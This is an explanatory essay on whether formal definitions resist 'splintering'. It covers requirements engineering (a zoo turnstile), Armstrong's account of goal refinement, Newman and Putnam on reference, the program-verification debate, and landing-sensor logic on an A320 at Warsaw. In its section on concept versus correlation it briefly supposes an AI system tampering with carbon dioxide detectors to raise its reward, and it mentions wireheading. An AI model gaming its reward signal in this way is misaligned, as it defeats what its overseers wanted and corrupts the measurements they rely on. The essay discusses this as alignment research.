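# Do formally defined concepts escape splintering when applied to the world?

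## What splintering is and how a specification is meant to work

A concept splinters when people adopt a better model of the world and find that several possible meanings of the concept, which always went together in the old model, can differ in the new one. For most of history, the woman who gave birth to a child was also the child's genetic parent, so nobody had to choose which fact made her the "mother". With surrogacy, these can be two different women. An older rule that gives some right to "the mother" now has two natural readings, and its wording does not settle which one the people who wrote it would have wanted.

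AI safety researchers expect the same problem with AI systems' goals. People state a goal in terms of one world model (the description of the world in which a goal or prediction is stated), the system learns a more detailed one, and the goal's terms splinter. Some of these researchers propose writing goals entirely in mathematics because they think mathematical terms do not change meaning as a system learns. Software engineers faced a similar question decades ago, when they asked what can still go wrong between a definition and the world if people define exactly what a machine must do and the machine does exactly that.

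A formal definition is stated wholly in a symbolic language with fixed rules, so a computer can check what follows from it. For example, x is a grandmother of z if x is the mother of some y who is a parent of z. Given a list of mothers and parents, a program can use this definition to pick out the grandmothers without error. But somebody has to compile the list, and the definition doesn't help them decide who counts as a mother or parent in hard cases. Grounding is the whole connection between formal symbols and the world. It includes the informal rules people use to apply the symbols, the sensors that feed a machine, and the units its numbers are in.

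### Requirement, specification and domain assumption

In the 1990s two researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories, Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, worked out a scheme for keeping track of this tie. Its best-known statement is their 1997 paper "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering". They separate three descriptions that engineers often run together. A requirement, R, is what people want to be true in the world once the system is running. A specification, S, is a formal statement of how the system must behave at its boundary with its surroundings. Between them stand the domain assumptions, W, which describe how the surroundings behave whatever the machine does. The engineers have done their job when

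W, S ⊢ R

The sign ⊢, which logicians happen to call a turnstile, means that one can deduce what stands on its right from what stands on its left. (The 1997 paper has the letter K, for knowledge, in place of W.)

In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) says that R must follow from W and S "with no further knowledge of the environment". If the argument needs some fact about how pumps respond or how pilots react, an engineer has to write that fact into W, where other people can see it and dispute it. Zave and Jackson also require that the specification contradict neither itself nor the environment, one of the conditions quoted in *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering* (2015). Without this condition, an engineer could deduce any requirement from an inconsistent W and S, because anything follows from a contradiction.

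Formal verification usually means proving mathematically that a system, or a model of it, meets its specification. Such a proof connects the program to S. Satisfying the customer also requires the deduction of R, and it requires W to be true, which mathematics cannot establish. *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012) describes the work that remains after engineers have found a suitable W and S as largely technical. That is a fair division of labour, though it places nearly all the contact with the world in the stage of finding W and S. Zave draws the same lesson from the 1997 paper, writing that for requirements the environment "is not the most important thing--it is the only thing".

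### A turnstile at a zoo

Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, apply the scheme to a zoo turnstile. The zoo has bought a turnstile with a coin slot, a rotating barrier and an electrical lock, and needs software for the small computer that controls it. A visitor pushes the barrier to an intermediate position, and it then keeps turning by itself and nudges the visitor into the zoo.

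They begin by choosing five kinds of event and giving each a designation, an informal rule linking a formal symbol to a thing or event in the world. *Push* stands for a visitor pushing the barrier to its intermediate position, *Enter* for a visitor pushing it all the way and so gaining entry, and *Coin* for a valid coin going into the slot. *Lock* and *Unlock* stand for the turnstile receiving the corresponding signals. The computer receives a signal for every *Push* and *Coin*, but not for *Enter*, the event the customer cares about. Only the computer sends the *Lock* and *Unlock* signals.

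| Part | What it contains for the turnstile |
|---|---|
| R, requirements | Entries never exceed coins. The machine does not prevent a visitor from entering while a coin is in credit. |
| W, domain assumptions | *Push* and *Enter* alternate, starting with *Push*. So long as *Unlock* and *Lock* signals alternate, starting with *Unlock*, nobody can push the barrier while it is locked. At least 750 milliseconds pass between a *Push* and its *Enter*, and at least 10 more before the next *Push*. |
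| S, specification | Alternate *Unlock* and *Lock*. Never unlock without a coin in credit, and never lock while there is one. When a coin comes into credit at a locked barrier, unlock within 250 milliseconds. When the credit runs out at an unlocked one, lock in less than 760 milliseconds unless another coin arrives. |

The reasoning from R to S starts from the fact that the computer cannot force anybody to pay, so it has to prevent entries. It cannot stop an entry directly either, because once a visitor has pushed, the barrier completes its turn. But since *Push* and *Enter* alternate, the number of entries is always equal to the number of pushes or one less. If the computer keeps pushes from exceeding coins, entries cannot exceed coins. That condition is a little stronger than what the customer asked for, but the computer can count both pushes and coins. To prevent a push, it must have the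 barrier locked in time. The hydraulic damping in the turnstile sets the deadline by keeping successive pushes at least 760 milliseconds apart.

Suppose a teacher puts in three coins for three pupils. The computer unlocks the barrier within a quarter of a second and leaves it unlocked while the pupils go through. After the third push, the number of pushes equals the number of coins, and the computer has up to 760 milliseconds to lock the barrier. If a fourth coin drops after 500 milliseconds, the computer can leave the barrier unlocked, so the queue moves more smoothly. A program that locks instantly after the third push would also meet the specification. Jackson and Zave prefer the program that waits, but the deduction gives no reason to choose it. More generally, *Mixed-Variable Requirements Roadmaps* (2011) finds that the scheme has no place for criteria for comparing solutions.

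Even in this small example, the requirement changed when it was formalized. The zoo wanted anyone who has paid to be allowed in. No machine can strictly guarantee that, because other visitors may be ahead in the queue or a police cordon may block the way. Jackson and Zave therefore weaken the requirement to a promise that the machine will not itself prevent entry. They also ignore the time a signal takes to travel down the wire, and they acknowledge that their derivation is too informal to count as a proof. These are reasonable choices about the world, and somebody has to make them before any proving starts.

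Suppose a programmer writes the control software and proves, with a computer checking every step, that it meets S. The proof covers the order and timing of four kinds of signal, but not the damping. If the hydraulic fluid leaks away and visitors can push twice within half a second, W is false. A program that waits 700 milliseconds before locking then still meets S, but people get in free, so R fails.

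*Enter* stands for pushing the barrier fully home, so a visitor who climbs over the barrier has not entered under the designation. The formal requirement that entries never exceed coins therefore remains true, as do W and S, even though the zoo has one more visitor than it has coins. The same thing happens when two children squeeze through on a single push. Rechecking the deduction won't reveal this failure, because the deduction is sound and all its premises hold.

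A third possibility is misformalisation, where a formal statement is well formed but does not express what its author meant. If someone had swapped two symbols and written that coins never exceed entries, the statement would still be well formed, but it would require the zoo to let people in before they pay. Verification tools would accept it as readily as the intended one.

### Designations, and what a definition adds

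A more careful designation can help with cases like the climber, but Jackson argues that the recognition rule in a designation is bound to be imperfect, because the natural world is informal and there may always be hard cases. Jackson's example is the one with which this subject began. If *Mother(x, y)* stands for "x is the mother of y", readers will wonder about stepmothers and adoptive mothers. "Natural mother" leaves surrogacy open. "Genetic mother" deals with all of these cases, but in 1997 Jackson still would not call it final, since a future technique might combine in one child the genetic inheritance of more than one mother. Mitochondrial donation has since produced children who carry DNA from two women, though only a tiny share of it comes from the donor.

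Jackson therefore sets a modest standard for a designation. The rule has to work well enough in today's world and in whatever the world becomes before the system is retired. "b is a bird" is good enough for software in a children's zoo but useless in a system for studying evolution. Every designation therefore has something like a shelf life. Formal reasoning is also limited, because the claim that a system meets its requirements cannot be more accurate than the match between the symbols and the things they stand for.

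Specifications seem exempt from splintering because, as Jackson explains, people have already engineered the boundary of a computer so that doubt does not arise there. People may argue about whether one car hit another in a traffic accident, but not about whether somebody hit a given key on a keyboard, because the circuitry determines what counts as a hit. Exactness is therefore easy to achieve at the boundary, but the requirement usually concerns things some way beyond it.

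A formal definition adds no new connection between the symbols and the world. Jackson illustrates this with a warehouse full of widgets. People can observe movements of stock, so these events get a designation. The *expected* stock can then be defined as the sum of all movements so far. If 100 widgets came in and 30 went out, the expected stock is 70, whatever is on the shelves. The *actual* stock is the number of widgets in the warehouse. It needs its own designation, and someone has to count it. If the count is 68, two widgets are missing, but the definition of expected stock still holds. The count instead refutes the assertion that the two numbers are always equal, and assertions of that kind belong in W.

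The warehouse example partly answers whether formal definitions are stable. They are stable in the way an abbreviation is, so "expected stock" will mean the same thing in a hundred years. Jackson notes that anyone can rewrite a description by replacing the defined terms with the designated terms they are built from, and the new version will be longer but mean exactly the same. Any uncertainty about the designated terms therefore carries over to the defined ones.

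Domain assumptions can also become false because the system changes its surroundings. Jackson says traffic patterns and human habits are notoriously hard to predict, so he wants W to describe the environment as it will be with the machine installed. For example, once regular visitors have learned to get around a turnstile, its environment is no longer the one its designers studied.

### Armstrong's account of splintering

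Zave and Jackson's scheme shows where a description connects to the world, but it has no way to describe what happens when the people or machines using the description come to see the world differently. Stuart Armstrong's *“Generalised” models*, a set of slides from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, gives a semi-formal account of this. It represents any model as M = {F, E, Q}. F is a set of features, such as temperature or colour. E is a set of environments, the combinations of feature values for which the model is supposed to work. Q is a probability distribution over E, which gives the model's predictions about how likely some facts are given others.

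The ideal gas law is an example. Its features are pressure, volume, temperature and amount of gas; its environments are ordinary conditions; and Q encodes the law relating the four quantities. The more accurate van der Waals equation takes account of the space the molecules occupy, which differs from gas to gas, so it needs an additional feature. A litre of gas at a given temperature and pressure is one environment in the ideal gas model but several in the van der Waals model, one for nitrogen, another for oxygen and so on.

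A new model M\* = {F\*, E\*, Q\*} is a refinement of M if there is a map q from environments in the new model to environments in the old. The map needs to be defined only on some part of E\*, called E\*₀, but it must reach every environment in E, so that the new model covers whatever the old one covered. For gases, q drops the size of the molecules. The new model must also match the old one in quality. When a question that the old model could answer is translated through q, the answer from Q\* must be at least as good as the answer from Q, judged by accuracy, simplicity or some mixture of them.

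Goals enter as reward functions. A reward function assigns a number to each environment, higher for better; write V for the old one, since R already stands for requirements. A refactoring of V is a reward function V\* on the new model that agrees with V wherever the old model applied:

V\*(e\*) = V(q(e\*)) for every e\* in E\*₀

Outside E\*₀ the equation places no constraint on V\* at all, and that is where the trouble comes from.

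Armstrong's running example uses "rubes", which are red, smooth cubes that do not glow in the dark, and "bleggs", which are blue, furred eggs that do. Suppose the old model has only colour and texture as features, and the reward is the number of red objects. A refinement then adds shape and glow. In a warehouse with 1,000 rubes and 2,000 bleggs, the reward was 1,000, and it is still 1,000 whether one counts red things, smooth things, cubes, or things that do not glow. A weighted sum of these four counts also equals 1,000 if the weights add up to 1, even if some are negative. The reward therefore has infinitely many refactorings, and so far it makes no difference which one a system has adopted.

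Then one red, furred cube arrives, which does not glow.

| Refactoring of "count the red objects" | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Red objects | 1,000 | 1,001 |
| Smooth objects | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Cubes | 1,000 | 1,001 |
| Half the red count plus half the smooth count | 1,000 | 1,000.5 |
| Twice the red count minus the smooth count | 1,000 | 1,002 |

The refinement that admits this object splinters the reward by leaving several natural refactorings that disagree. A disagreement over one object in three thousand is probably harmless if the system only counts objects. But if the system can also manufacture them, and furred red cubes are cheap to make, the disagreement can grow. Making a million of them would bring the red count to 1,001,000 and leave the smooth count at 1,000. The system should keep making them if its goal is to increase the red count, but doing so would waste resources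 if its goal is to increase the smooth count.

Splintering happens only when features that used to vary together now vary separately and the goal depends on which of them one follows. Adding detail to a model is not enough. Suppose the old model had two colours and the refined one has four: red, reddish purple, bluish purple and blue. If every rube is red or reddish purple and every blegg is blue or bluish purple, "red" becomes "red or reddish purple", and all the refactorings still give the same total. In the gas example, a reward for keeping pressure below some limit also carries over unchanged to the van der Waals model, because pressure is still a feature and the limit still picks out the same gauge readings.

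### Where the account is loose

Without the word "natural" in this definition, every change to the world would splinter every goal, and the concept would be empty. An example is the rule "count the red objects, except for this one", where "this one" is a newly delivered, ordinary rube. The rule agrees with the old reward on every old environment, so it is a refactoring, but it disagrees with "count the red objects" once the rube arrives. One can invent such a rule for any goal and any new object.

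A natural refactoring must be simple and must match the old reward at least approximately. Neither condition has a fixed measure. Simplicity depends on the model's vocabulary. A rule about temperature is short if the model has temperature as a feature, and longer if the feature is the departure from some standard temperature. How closely the rewards must match depends on how much error someone will accept. So splintering is a matter of degree, and two careful people could disagree about whether a given refinement has caused it.

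Whether a goal splinters can also depend on the steps taken to reach the new model. Suppose a system learned to count red objects in a place where everything red was also a cube. If it moves to the wider world with colour as its only feature, the natural continuation is to count red things, and that remains true when shape is added afterwards. If both changes happen in one step, there are two natural continuations, counting red things and counting cubes, even though the starting and end points are the same. On this account, it is safer to compare the new model directly with the one in which people first gave the goal, because a series of steps that each have one natural continuation can hide the fact that nobody chose between the alternatives.

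In the slides, Armstrong replaces the map q with a more general relation between old and new environments, and requires that no set of new environments be more probable than the old environments linked to it. An environment containing a red furred cube is linked to nothing in the old model, so its probability must be zero. That probability can rise only through a separate change to Q, which Armstrong calls an improvement. The slides list as one weakness of the formalism that it does not integrate improvements, so the step that causes the problem for the furred cube lies outside the mathematics. The account is still useful because it locates the problem precisely, in the environments that the old goal never had to cover, and leaves to judgement which extensions deserve to be taken seriously.

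### Ontology shifts, unfamiliar situations and broken ties

Armstrong applies the idea to "most of AI safety", in the words of one slide. That is too broad for judging real failures, because a goal can differ from what people wanted for three reasons, which have different remedies.

An ontology shift is a change in the basic kinds of thing that a world model contains. Armstrong's examples come from physics, where elements with natural motions gave way to forces and masses, then to curved space-time and to quantum states. A term from the older theory may have no single counterpart in the newer one. Special relativity, for example, splinters "total rest mass". Only the description of the world has changed, and people must decide what an old goal means in the new vocabulary.

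A situation can be unfamiliar without requiring new vocabulary. The furred cube combines properties that the refined model already contained but that had not appeared together before. Machine-learning researchers call a system "out of distribution" when its inputs differ from those it was trained on, and Armstrong's slides describe this as the current machine-learning version of the splintering problem. The two overlap but can occur separately. A program that sorts rubes from bleggs by colour alone will misclassify a red egg, but it has not refined its model, because it still uses the same features. Any splintering is in the minds of the people who now have to say what they want done with red eggs.

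Another problem is a broken tie between a symbol and the thing it is supposed to stand for. Jackson gives the example of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant, to which a misleading indicator on the control panel contributed. The indicator showed that a valve was shut when it was open, because the builders had connected it to the current in the electromagnet that worked the valve. The current usually matched the valve's position, but it didn't in this case. The requirement was easy to state formally. In Jackson's version, the indicator shows "shut" if and only if the valve is shut. The indicator failed to meet it even though nobody's concept of a shut valve had splintered and physics had not changed.

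A splintered goal leaves people with a real choice about how to extend it. For example, no sensor can settle who is the mother of a child with three genetic parents. The operators at Three Mile Island had no such choice to make, because they wanted to know whether the valve was shut, and a better sensor would have told them. One could still describe the case as splintering, since "current off" and "valve shut" were features that varied together and then stopped doing so. Armstrong treats wireheading, in which a system secures its reward signal without doing what the signal was meant to reward, in this way.

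Any of these could happen to the zoo's turnstile. A cold winter might change the damping and let visitors push faster than the designers measured. The coin slot might send its signal whenever somebody thumps it. Or the zoo might start to take cards, where the bank authorises a payment at the gate but may still reverse it a week later. The rule that nobody enters without paying could then require either an authorised payment or one that is never reversed, a distinction nobody had needed to make with coins.

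## The argument that mathematical definitions are immune, and the replies

The zoo's rule about payment splinters because people use the word "pay" for several events that used to happen together. Mathematical terms seem different. A prime number is a whole number above 1 whose only divisors are 1 and itself, and no discovery in physics will change which numbers those are. Orthogonal, an organisation that set out in 2023 to do AI alignment research, bases its programme on this contrast. Its researchers expect a powerful AI system to revise its picture of the world many times, breaking any goal that points at human concepts inside that picture. They therefore want a goal made entirely of mathematics that would lead a computer with unlimited time to act well if it pursued it. Engineers would then build a real system that comes close enough.

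In steps, the case for immunity is:

1. An ontology shift harms a goal by changing what the goal's terms mean.
2. The terms of pure mathematics get their meaning from axioms.
3. Those axioms do not change as a system learns about the world.
4. So an ontology shift cannot harm a goal written wholly in mathematics.

### Testing the premises

The first premise is true of "mother" and "total rest mass". But the conclusion follows only if ontology shifts do no harm except by changing a term's meaning. A shift can also make a precise term unsuited to its purpose without changing its meaning. Doctors once tried to lower patients' total blood cholesterol because high totals went with heart disease. Researchers then learned to distinguish the particles that carry cholesterol, and found that some kinds go with more heart disease and others with less. "Total cholesterol" still means exactly what it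 did, since it is a sum, but lowering it is no longer quite what doctors want.

The second premise fits definitions better than it fits concepts. Mathematicians usually have a concept before they have axioms for it, and they sometimes find that it covers two things. Among the whole numbers, a prime does not break up into smaller factors, and it never divides a product without dividing one of the numbers in it. These two properties always go together in the whole numbers, but not in some wider number systems, such as the numbers a + b√−5 with a and b whole. In that system 2 still does not break up, yet it divides 6, which equals (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), without dividing either factor. Mathematicians now call a number like this "irreducible" and reserve "prime" for numbers with the second property. The concept of a prime therefore splintered within pure mathematics. Either definition is exact once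 written down, but a goal about "primes" from before the split would have had two natural continuations.

No proof can show that a definition captures the concept people had in mind, because that concept is informal. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Perlis and Lipton, 1979) opens with the logician J. Barkley Rosser making this point to someone who proposes a precise definition of logical correctness. Rosser asks how they intend to show that the definition matches the vague feeling it is meant to capture, and adds that "intuition is the final authority".

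A more technical gap is that, in ordinary first-order logic, the usual axioms of arithmetic are true of the whole numbers and also of stranger systems with extra, infinitely large elements. Finite calculations give the same results in all these systems, so 7 × 8 is always 56, and a program that stops after a million steps does so in every system. But some programs run for ever although the axioms do not prove it, and in some of the stranger systems such a program "stops" after an infinitely large number of steps. This is a minor worry because mathematicians mean the ordinary numbers, but it matters a little for goals that mention what a computer would do with unlimited time.

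The third premise holds up best. In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, Paulson (2025) writes, "If something is a theorem, it will always be a theorem." Paulson points out that the Greeks knew the Earth was round and still built geometry on infinite flat planes. After Einstein, physicists gave up the claim that Euclid's straight lines describe physical space exactly, but the theorem that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees still follows from Euclid's axioms.

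Suppose an engineer before Einstein had told a machine to keep three spacecraft at the corners of a triangle with straight sides. Near a star, a ray of light and a tightly stretched string follow slightly different paths between the same two points, and either could reasonably count as "straight". The formal definition of a triangle hasn't changed, but the goal has splintered at the designation.

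### Theorems and diamonds

A mathematical goal such as "prove theorem T" is stable because a computer can check a proof without any knowledge of physics. For the same reason, it places no limits on anything outside mathematics, including how much electricity the machine may use and whom it may harm while it looks for the proof. A goal about the world needs at least one term that refers to something physical, and the meaning of that term can shift.

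Misformalisation can occur even when the goal is purely mathematical and there is no physical world to misdescribe. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, imagines a programmer who wants to factor numbers and specifies that, given C, the program must produce A and B such that A × B = C. The programmer proves that the program meets this specification, tries 14, and gets 1 and 14. A second version forbids 1 as an answer, but a program can meet it by returning −1 and −14. If the programmer then asks for two whole factors greater than 1, no program can meet the specification when C is 13.

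"Make diamonds" is a goal about the world. A diamond is a crystal in which each atom has four neighbours in a particular repeating pattern. A mathematician can define that pattern exactly, as an arrangement of points and lines, without mentioning atoms. But silicon crystallises in the same pattern, so the designer has to add that the atoms are carbon. Carbon is the element with six protons in its nucleus, so the designer then has to explain "proton". Each definition relies on another physical term. Orthogonal's researchers accept this, and consider diamonds a harder target than the one they use, a particular piece of data.

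The chain might end if the designer wrote down the entire pattern of relations among all the things in the world, because perhaps only one assignment of symbols to things would fit that pattern.

### Newman's objection

The mathematician Newman addressed a version of that hope in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928). Bertrand Russell had argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that people know only the structure of the world beyond their perceptions, and nothing about its qualities. Newman accepted Russell's exact notion of structure and drew an awkward consequence from it.

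Two systems have the same structure if someone can pair off their members so that related members of one always match related members of the other. Newman's example is a group of people, some of whom know each other. If we draw a dot for each person and a line between any two who know each other, the drawing has the same structure as the group. If A knows B, B knows C, C knows D, D knows A, and no other two people know each other, the drawing is a ring.

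In mathematics a set of pairs is a relation, so any four things form a ring under some relation. For example, one relation pairs a shoe with the moon, the moon with a teaspoon, the teaspoon with a cathedral and the cathedral with the shoe. The same is true of any structure and any collection with the right number of members. Anyone who learns only that the world has structure W under *some* relation has therefore learned almost nothing. As *Is Structure Not Enough* restates the result, only the number of objects is left to discover by observation. If the world already contained enough things, a machine with the goal of giving it such a structure would have nothing to do.

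The natural objection is that arbitrary pairings, such as a shoe with the moon, shouldn't count, and Newman considers several ways of excluding them. One is to name the relation, as Russell does when he calls it "causal continuity", which holds between adjoining events. If that phrase is only a label for whatever relation has structure W, it adds nothing, and if people know independently what it means, they know something that is not structural. Russell could also admit only "real" relations and exclude bare lists of pairs. But once the objects have names, one can find relations that are trivial without being mere lists. With four objects called a, α, β and γ, the relation "has a name from a different alphabet" links a to each of the others. Finally, Russell could require the relation to be "important". But people can't compare the importance of relations if they know only which objects each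 one links, and Newman thinks it absurd to count importance among the basic qualities of the world's constituents.

Newman concludes that Russell has to admit some direct acquaintance with what it is for two events to be next to each other. It is uncertain exactly how Russell took this, since Landini (2018) argues in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy* that the printed text of Russell's letter to Newman of 24 April 1928 lacks a crucial "not". *Russell and the Newman Problem Revisited* later proposes avoiding the appeal to importance by giving priority to the structure that observers met first. That may well favour the right relation, but the order in which people observed things is a historical fact, so the formalism still depends on something outside itself.

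### Putnam's permutation and two replies

In 1981 the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that replacing the one unnamed relation in Newman's theorem with many predicates and axioms does not escape the problem the theorem raises. His argument works even for a world of three objects: a diamond, a piece of glass and a piece of chalk. The formal language has a predicate for each object and a relation, *Harder*. We can shift every role one place, so that the glass takes the diamond's role, the chalk takes the glass's and the diamond takes the chalk's.

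| Symbol | Intended interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| *Diamond* | the diamond | the glass |
| *Glass* | the glass | the chalk |
| *Chalk* | the chalk | the diamond |
| *Harder* | diamond over glass, glass over chalk, diamond over chalk | glass over chalk, chalk over diamond, glass over diamond |

Under the permuted interpretation, the sentence "every *Diamond* is *Harder* than every *Chalk*" is about the glass and the diamond. It is still true, because that pair is on the permuted list for *Harder*. Every other sentence in the language also keeps its truth value. Three objects allow six such interpretations, and each sentence has the same truth value under all six. Someone who objects that hardness has to do with scratching can add a symbol *Scratches* and an axiom connecting it to *Harder*, but the permutation then shifts *Scratches* as well. More axioms can rule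 out worlds with a different structure, but they can't single out one of the six interpretations.

According to causal theories of reference, which Saul Kripke and Putnam himself developed in the 1970s, "diamond" stands for diamonds because people were dealing with diamonds when the word came into use, and then passed the word on. The glass played no part in that history. Putnam replied that the word "causes" is as open to permutation as any other. David Lewis thought this missed the point, because under the causal theory causation itself fixes reference, whatever sentences about causation mean.

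Lewis himself replies that some properties are more natural than others. Being a diamond marks a real division in the world, whereas the permuted *Harder* is a collection of pairs with nothing in common. The correct interpretation makes most of what people say true and also, as far as it can, assigns natural properties to their words. Lewis accepts roughly what Newman called absurd, a ranking of properties built into the world. This seems reasonable, since chemistry is hard to make sense of without some such ranking.

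If either reply works, something outside the formalism connects a symbol to its object, either the history of the word or the structure of the world. Adding the axiom "these terms refer to natural properties" would not help, because the permuted interpretation would make that axiom true too. A designer could instead program a system to prefer interpretations with short descriptions, but the length of a description depends on the vocabulary, as it does for Armstrong's natural refactorings.

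Lewis's view offers some help to people who want stable goals. If "diamond" refers to a natural kind, it referred to crystalline carbon before anyone had heard of carbon, and chemists could change their theories without changing what the word referred to. This works when there is exactly one natural kind for the word to refer to. "Jade" turned out to cover two different minerals, so an old instruction to collect jade splinters.

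Machines and people often manage without settling any of this. Zaccarini and Masolo (2025), in *Coordination, Semantics and Ontologies*, describe somebody who believes in the Greek gods and says "Zeus is in bad mood" whenever rain is coming. A listener who rejects the gods can still learn to expect rain from the remark, just as they could from a barometer, because the correlation is reliable even though the two people don't share a meaning. The remark stops being a reliable sign of rain if the speaker starts blaming Zeus for earthquakes too.

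### Proofs about programs

Computer scientists had a similar argument in the 1980s about whether anyone can prove a program correct. Smith's paper begins with a false alarm on 5 October 1960. Radar signals from the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reflected off the moon, which had risen, and the station reported a large force of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The people who met to assess the threat doubted the report, partly because Khrushchev was in New York.

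A proof that the software met its specification would not have prevented the alarm, because the designers' model had not allowed for the moon. Smith distinguishes the program, the model and the world. A proof concerns the link between the program and the model, and no theory covers the link between the model and the world. Smith therefore wants computer scientists to say "relative consistency" instead of "correctness", since a proof compares two formal descriptions of much the same sort. Everyone agreed that the moon was not a missile, so the concept of a missile had not splintered. In Zave and Jackson's scheme, the fault at Thule was a false domain assumption about where strong echoes come from.

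Smith makes an exception for mathematics. Its subject is models in the first place, so its link to the world is "relatively unproblematic". The immunity argument therefore holds, but only for goals that are not about the world.

Ladkin (1996), in *Limiting Program Verification*, objects that a mathematical description need not be a distorted copy. A model aircraft in a wind tunnel is a separate object that resembles the real one in some respects, whereas someone who counts five oranges in a bowl learns an exact fact about the bowl itself. Ladkin is right that leaving things out is different from getting them wrong. But the count is exact only after someone has decided what qualifies as an orange, including whether a mandarin does.

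The philosopher James Fetzer went further than Smith in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), arguing that the notion of verifying programs relies on an ambiguity. An algorithm is a logical structure that people can prove things about, but a program in a computer is part of a chain of physical causes, and nobody can establish by deduction alone what a physical thing will do. Ten researchers replied in a letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues, 1989), calling the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and accusing Fetzer of inventing the claim that verification gives an absolute guarantee. Fetzer answered that the claim appeared in the work of Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra. He distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but does not apply to physical systems, from relative verification, which applies to them but is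 not conclusive.

Whether Hoare promised too much depends partly on the meaning of "environment". In 1969 he called programming an exact science, in which one can in principle deduce from a program's text all the consequences of running it "in any given environment". Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, quoted the passage without those four words, and the mathematician Richard Dudley complained. Barwise replied that restoring them would not settle the matter, because computer scientists use "environment" both for a program's physical surroundings and for abstract mathematical objects. He calls this kind of conflation the Fallacy of Identification. "Program" is ambiguous in the same way, and Hähnle (2022), in *Program and Code*, proposes keeping that word for the mathematical object and using "code" for what runs on the machine.

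Barwise treats verification as applied mathematics, with the same strengths and limits as any other kind. A theorem about a model applies to a real computer to the extent that the model fits it, and for computers the fit is usually good. The fit is much worse for a computer's surroundings, which include its users and what they believe about it. Barwise writes that modelling the computer or the solar system is "a piece of cake" compared with modelling these surroundings.

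Fetzer had said that verification was impossible even in theory, a claim that a single counterexample would refute. Ladkin (2019) gives one in *Fetzer*, a message to a mailing list on system safety. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification. If the specification is logically equivalent to TRUE, every program meets it, and the proof takes one step. The logic is sound, but even a program that crashes immediately meets this specification. Ladkin can be certain about a physical machine because the specification requires nothing of it, much as "prove theorem T" is stable because it leaves out the world.

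Most specifications that anyone would pay for require more. In *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, John McCarthy (1989), one of the founders of AI research, takes the example of a program that controls landings at an airport. He distinguishes an "illocutionary" specification, which relates the program's inputs to its instructions to pilots, from a "perlocutionary" one, which requires that the aircraft land safely. The names come from the difference between commanding someone to do something and getting them to do it. Whether the program gives the right instructions is a purely mathematical question, but whether the aircraft land safely also depends on the sensors, the radio, the pilots' obedience and the absence of aircraft that do not use the system. Given a mathematical theory of pilots and aircraft, one could also prove that the aircraft would land safely, but the proof would apply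 to real landings only if the theory were true.

Paulson says that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who thinks verification can replace testing altogether. Such people existed, since McCarthy gives the elimination of testing on individual cases as the goal of the field. Practice has since become more modest. Paulson reports that the developers of seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, still test its speed, the code that the proof assumes to be correct, and whether its interface is the one they intended. Nancy Leveson, who signed the letter against Fetzer, has since come very close to Smith's position, writing that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models" in a column that the blogger egdaylight quotes.

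### Concept or correlation

Another defence of immunity comes from the people who described splintering. Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman use the example of attainable utility, a formula meant to limit an AI's power, which works in ordinary situations but stops working in unusual ones. They first describe this as a splintering of the concept of power, but they allow that it could equally be described as a breakdown in the correlation between the formula and limited power, with the concepts themselves unchanged.

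In another of their examples, an AI system's reward rises as the carbon dioxide readings from a network of detectors fall, and the system tampers with the detectors. We can say that "measured carbon dioxide" has splintered, that the readings no longer track the gas, or that the reward no longer tracks what people wanted. All three descriptions fit the same events, so we are free to choose among them. Armstrong and Gorman explain that most descriptive labels stand for bundles of correlated features, so a label breaks down when those features are no longer correlated.

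The two accounts of a single failure, then, differ only in wording. But this means anyone can make any concept immune by declaring that it means exactly what its formula says and attributing each failure to broken correlations. "Total cholesterol" is immune in this way, and so was "current off" at Three Mile Island.

The choice of description matters more to a designer, because it suggests a remedy. If a correlation has broken, the designer can record it as a domain assumption, measure both quantities and set off an alarm when they diverge. A second network of detectors, out of the system's reach, would do this for carbon dioxide. No instrument can do this for a splintered concept such as "mother". Probably none can for "power" either, because people have not agreed on which kinds of influence count. Saying that only the correlation between the formula and power has failed assumes that "power"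 was already definite enough to correlate with something.

A fixed formula also limits what a system can detect. Suppose the system in Armstrong's warehouse keeps several candidate meanings of its goal, such as counting red things and counting smooth things. It can work out that these give different results for the furred red cube, and ask its operators before making any more. A system with a single exact formula for "red" gets only one result, so nothing prompts it to ask, and it carries on. Its designers have to put the check somewhere else, for instance by having a person inspect the warehouse and question why it contains a million furred cubes.

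## Landing signals at Warsaw in 1993 and on Mars in 1999

Airliners rely on an exact formula of this kind for a simpler concept than power, that of being on the ground. After a landing, panels called ground spoilers rise from the wings to destroy their lift, and thrust reversers direct the engines' thrust forwards. Either could cause a crash if it operated in flight, so the computers keep both locked until certain sensor readings indicate a landing. On 14 September 1993 Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 with 70 people on board, touched down at Warsaw, and those readings appeared nine seconds later.

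### What counted as being on the ground

The conditions come from Poland's official inquiry, the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994). Let C₁ be true when the left main landing gear carries enough weight to compress its shock absorber, or strut, which takes at least 6,300 kg. Let v₁ be the speed of the left main wheels' rotation, in knots. C₂ and v₂ are the same for the right side. Once the crew have selected the devices, they operate when these formulas are true:

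Spoilers: (C₁ and C₂) or (v₁ > 72 and v₂ > 72)

Reversers: C₁ and C₂

The wheel brakes have a separate condition. According to the commission's technical description, they can start once the wheels turn at 80 per cent of a computer-calculated reference speed, but its narrative of the accident gives the threshold as 72 knots.

These formulas mention loads and rotation but not the runway. To get from them to what people want, the designers need domain assumptions, the W of Zave and Jackson's scheme. For the spoilers they need two:

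- If the aircraft is down on the runway, the formula becomes true almost at once.
- If the formula is true, the aircraft is down on the runway.

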